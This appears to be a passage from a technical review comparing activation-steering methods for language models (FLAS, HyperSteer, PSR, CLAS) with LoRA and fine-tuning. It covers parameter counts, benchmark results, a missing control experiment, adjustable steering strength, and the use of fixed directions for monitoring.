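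In practice, the difference between a trained steering network and fine-tuning seems small. Adila and colleagues combined LoRA with an activation adapter, forcing the two to write in different directions. Across nine model-benchmark pairs, the combination scored highest in three and tied for first in two.

They also measured how much of the effect of fine-tuning a simple edit can reproduce. The table gives the average accuracy gap to full fine-tuning, in percentage points, over six reasoning benchmarks. The edits are linear and apply at every layer. With one direction, the edit adds a vector in that fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the activation.

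| Model | Fixed vector per layer | One direction, variable strength | Eight directions | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

Training eight linear directions comes within a point of full fine-tuning with 0.04% as many trained parameters, though LoRA does better on Qwen3-4B. Adding a nonlinearity changed little. In an instruction-following test on Llama-3.1-8B, the nonlinear adapter won 11.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and the linear one won 11.0%, with standard errors of about 0.5. With reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the nonlinear adapter scored 84.7% and the linear one 84.3%.

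Each of those adapters learned a single task. FLAS handles thousands of concepts with one block and can't be linear throughout. If its velocity were Ah + Bc, with c a vector for the concept, concepts would differ only in the fixed vector Bc. The concept has to change how the edit responds to the activation. A hypernetwork that outputs a small linear map for each concept could also do this, much as HyperTransport does for images. Comparing it with FLAS would show whether the edit itself needs to be nonlinear.

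### Parameters, data and a missing control

The methods differ far more in size and training data than in the form of their edits. PSR and CLAS, the two linear or gated methods in the table, are described in detail below. The parameter counts in the first three rows follow from each model's width and number of layers.

| Method and base model | Trainable parameters | Training examples | Training signal | New at test time |
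|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 72 for its concept | next-word loss | prompts |
| PSR, all layers, Gemma-2-2B | about 120,000 | 72 for its concept | activations of a prompted model | prompts |
| CLAS, Llama-3.1-8B | about 131,000 | 10 answers, plus up to 200 labelled prompts | next-word loss | prompts |
| L2S, LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.8 million | about 1,200 questions | target vectors | questions |
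| TruthFlow, 4,096-entry activations | about 110 million | 408 question pairs | flow matching | questions |
| LoRA in AxBench | depends on the rank | 72 for its concept | next-word loss | prompts |
| SFT, Gemma-2-2B | about 2.6 billion | 72 for its concept | next-word loss | prompts |
| FLAS, Gemma-2-2B | 97.6 million | about 1.1 million | next-word loss and a penalty | prompts and concepts |
| HyperSteer, Gemma-2-2B | over 2.5 billion | about 1.15 million | next-word loss | prompts and concepts |

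FLAS and HyperSteer are both large enough to memorise their training set. A lookup table with one fixed vector for each of 16,000 concepts would hold about 37 million numbers. FLAS has 2.6 times as many parameters, and HyperSteer nearly 70 times as many. Good scores on concepts seen in training are therefore weak evidence that the networks do more than memorise, and the main evidence comes from the held-out tests.

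The comparison with LoRA is uneven for the same reason. A LoRA adapter in AxBench is trained only on the answers for its own concept. HyperSteer is also trained on the answers for all the other concepts, from which it can learn how to work any concept into an answer or how GPT-4o mini writes. The comparison also depends on the loss. On Gemma-2-2B, LoRA scores 0.641 with the standard loss and 0.793 with the preference objective RePS, while HyperSteer scores 0.742 on familiar concepts.

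Jin and colleagues leave the held-out column blank for LoRA, LoReFT and SFT because these methods "do not support zero-shot steering". For LoRA, this limitation comes from training one adapter per concept. One could train a single LoRA adapter on the same 1.1 million examples with the concept written into the prompt, and it would then accept a new concept like any other instruction. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report this control. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* doesn't include it for SFT either, since the paper trains and tests SFT on only 20 concepts to save compute.

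The control adapter would learn GPT-4o mini's style from the same answers as FLAS, so any bias in the judge toward that style would raise both scores. If the adapter matched FLAS on new concepts, the gains would come from the data and the written description, and editing activations would add nothing. If FLAS still did better, that would be the first good evidence that its architecture helps.

Fine-tuning can also generalize beyond its training examples, so working on unseen concepts doesn't distinguish steering from fine-tuning. Instruction tuning, for example, turns a raw language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on many written requests so that it will follow new ones. HyperSteer and FLAS do something similar for a narrower family of requests. Activation edits can also teach a model to follow instructions in general. In the instruction-following test above, Adila and colleagues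 trained on about 52,000 examples, and a nonlinear adapter with 0.05% of the model's parameters scored 11.3%, compared with 11.5% for full fine-tuning.

### PSR: a fixed direction and a gate

If a trained network's main advantage is that it adapts to the input, a much smaller edit may be enough. To find one, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treated prompting as an activation edit. They took an answer that a model wrote under a prompt asking for a trait, such as sycophancy, and ran the model on that answer twice, with and without the request. The difference between the two activations at each token is the edit that the prompt makes.

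The size of this edit varied greatly from token to token. It was large at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from the trait, and close to zero at many other tokens. Additive steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their replacement, PSR (prompt steering replacement), keeps one direction z but lets the activation set the strength:

h′ = h + α ReLU(w·h + b) z.

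The vector w determines when to steer, and z is the direction of the edit. If w·h + b is −0.4 at some token, the activation there doesn't change. If it is 1.5, the edit is 1.5αz. This is an adapter layer with a single hidden unit. One version of PSR edits a single layer and another, A-PSR, edits all of them.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR in two ways. The first minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those of the prompted model, at the edited layer and all later ones. The second is the usual next-word loss. They ran fixed vectors through the same training, which separates the effect of the gate from the effects of the loss and the number of layers. These are the AxBench scores:

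| Layers edited | Training signal | 2B, fixed | 2B, gated | 9B, fixed | 9B, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 only | next-word loss | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| 20 only | prompted activations | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| All | next-word loss | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.827 |
| All | prompted activations | 0.783 | 0.871 | 1.053 | 1.120 |

Averaged over the table, the gate adds 0.04 to the score and editing all layers adds 0.25. On concepts seen in training, fixed vectors at every layer of Gemma-2-2B score 0.783 with about 60,000 numbers per concept, while HyperSteer scores 0.742 with 2.5 billion parameters. On the 9B model, the fixed vectors score 1.053 and HyperSteer scores 1.091. Results were similar in the independent comparison of 23 methods.

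The gate helps more on other tasks. In steering towards personality traits at one layer, it raised the trait score by 10 to 12 points out of 100 on three models, at equal coherence. It made almost no difference when all layers were edited. Heyman and Vandeputte found that when an edit applies the same vector at every token, later layers partly move its effect to the tokens where a prompt would have acted. Editing more layers gives the model more chances to do this, which may be why the gate matters less there.

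On instructions about format, such as the number of sections in an answer, a fixed vector at one layer succeeded 11% to 19% of the time and the gated one 55% to 66%, depending on the model. Many of these instructions apply only at some places in the text, so a constant push works poorly for them. Prompting still did better than single-layer PSR on three of the four models. For several types of instruction, training barely brought PSR closer to the prompt's effect, and Heyman and Vandeputte suggest giving the edit more than one direction. This is the best evidence in their work that one direction with variable strength isn't always enough, but it supports adding directions, not necessarily using a nonlinear map.

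### CLAS: strength as a linear function of the activation

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, remove even the ReLU. Their method, CLAS, computes

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

at every layer. The direction d comes from a probe trained on up to 200 prompts labelled for the concept, and stays fixed. The "sensing vector" c and the constant c₀ then learn from ten example answers through next-word loss. By the algebra above, this is a rank-1 linear adapter plus a bias, with half of the adapter frozen.

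Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on tasks such as reasoning step by step, translating, and answering in C++ when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The table gives the average accuracy on ten tasks. All methods apply rank-1 edits.

| Base model | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 73.7% |
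| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1% | 88.4% | 77.9% | 84.9% |

CLAS beats a fixed steering strength on every model, by 6 to 22 points. Nearly all of the gain comes from complex tasks. Averaged over the models, CLAS gained 34 points on step-by-step mathematics and 1.5 on positive sentiment, but did about 5 points worse than a fixed strength on elaborate vocabulary. Because its strength can change sign within one answer, CLAS could also make one field of a JSON record more positive and another more negative. PSR's gate can't do this because its output never goes below zero.

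The result somewhat overstates the value of context, because the fixed method uses one strength for all layers, chosen by a search, whereas CLAS learns a separate strength for each layer as well as how it depends on the activation. CLAS also gets its direction from 200 labelled prompts that LoRA and ReFT never see, so its lead over them with ten training answers comes partly from having more data. On the smallest model, LoRA and ReFT both beat CLAS. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (October 2026) extends the idea by testing CLAS and a jointly trained version on combinations of languages and behaviours.

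When Hsu and colleagues replaced d with a random vector at each layer and trained only c and c₀, CLAS averaged 72% on Qwen2.5-7B over all eleven tasks, compared with 65% for the probe's direction at a fixed strength. On the other three models, it did worse than the fixed-strength probe direction but far better than a fixed-strength random vector. A random direction has no connection to the task, so this success must come from the trained reading vectors, which makes the method hard to distinguish from a small LoRA. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that the steering direction represents the behaviour.

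These experiments give good support to adaptive strength and to editing many layers, and little to nonlinearity, but they don't settle the matter for FLAS. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, single-layer PSR scores 0.618 on the concepts it trained on, while even the one-step version of FLAS scores 0.837 on new ones. The difference could come from FLAS's freedom to change direction or from its million training examples. Billa's framework suggests that a nonlinear edit could matter most for concepts that a nonlinear probe can read from an activation but the model's output layer can't. His steering tests use difference-of-means vectors, which fail on such concepts, so they don't show whether a trained network would succeed.

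### The strength dial and the off switch

One reply is that steering networks remain different from fine-tuning because a user can turn them down or off. Setting T = 0 in FLAS or α = 0 in HyperSteer returns the base model exactly. But the same holds for adapters. LoRA stores its update BA apart from the frozen weights, so the model can run with

W + αBA

for any α, and α = 0 removes the adapter. An adapter layer scales the same way, h + αW₂φ(W₁h). Even full fine-tuning has a dial, W + α(W_ft − W), where W_ft are the fine-tuned weights, if someone keeps the original weights.

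FLAS has a stronger case for offering useful control over steering strength because it trains with T drawn from a range, whereas an adapter trained only at α = 1 may behave badly at 0.5 or 2. But LoRA could also be trained with a random α. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* describes adjustable strength as the remaining advantage of activation steering, but it evaluates LoRA at only one setting, so it doesn't test whether scaling LoRA would offer the same control.

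### What a readable direction is good for

A fixed vector has uses beyond steering, and a network that computes a new shift at every token loses some of them. The simplest is monitoring. Projecting an activation onto the vector can show whether the concept is present, even when nobody is steering. Hsu and colleagues tested this on eleven concepts with a linear classifier on the projection. Averaged over layers, the classifier was right 93% to 97% of the time with the probe directions that CLAS uses, depending on the model. It was right 70% to 74% of the time with directions learned by LoRA, 68% to 74% with those learned by ReFT, and 66% to 68% with random ones. The test used the direction that each adapter writes, but the direction it reads, which determines when it acts, might make a better monitor.

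Researchers can also partly predict what a vector will do before using it. Billa passed steering vectors through the model's output layer to see which words they favoured, and the score for the target word correlated with the actual effect of steering at 0.73 to 0.84 across three models. HyperSteer partly keeps this option because it outputs one vector per prompt, which a researcher can inspect before using it. FLAS gives each token its own displacement, which depends on text the model hasn't written yet, so researchers have to run it on a new concept and read the answers to find out what it will do.
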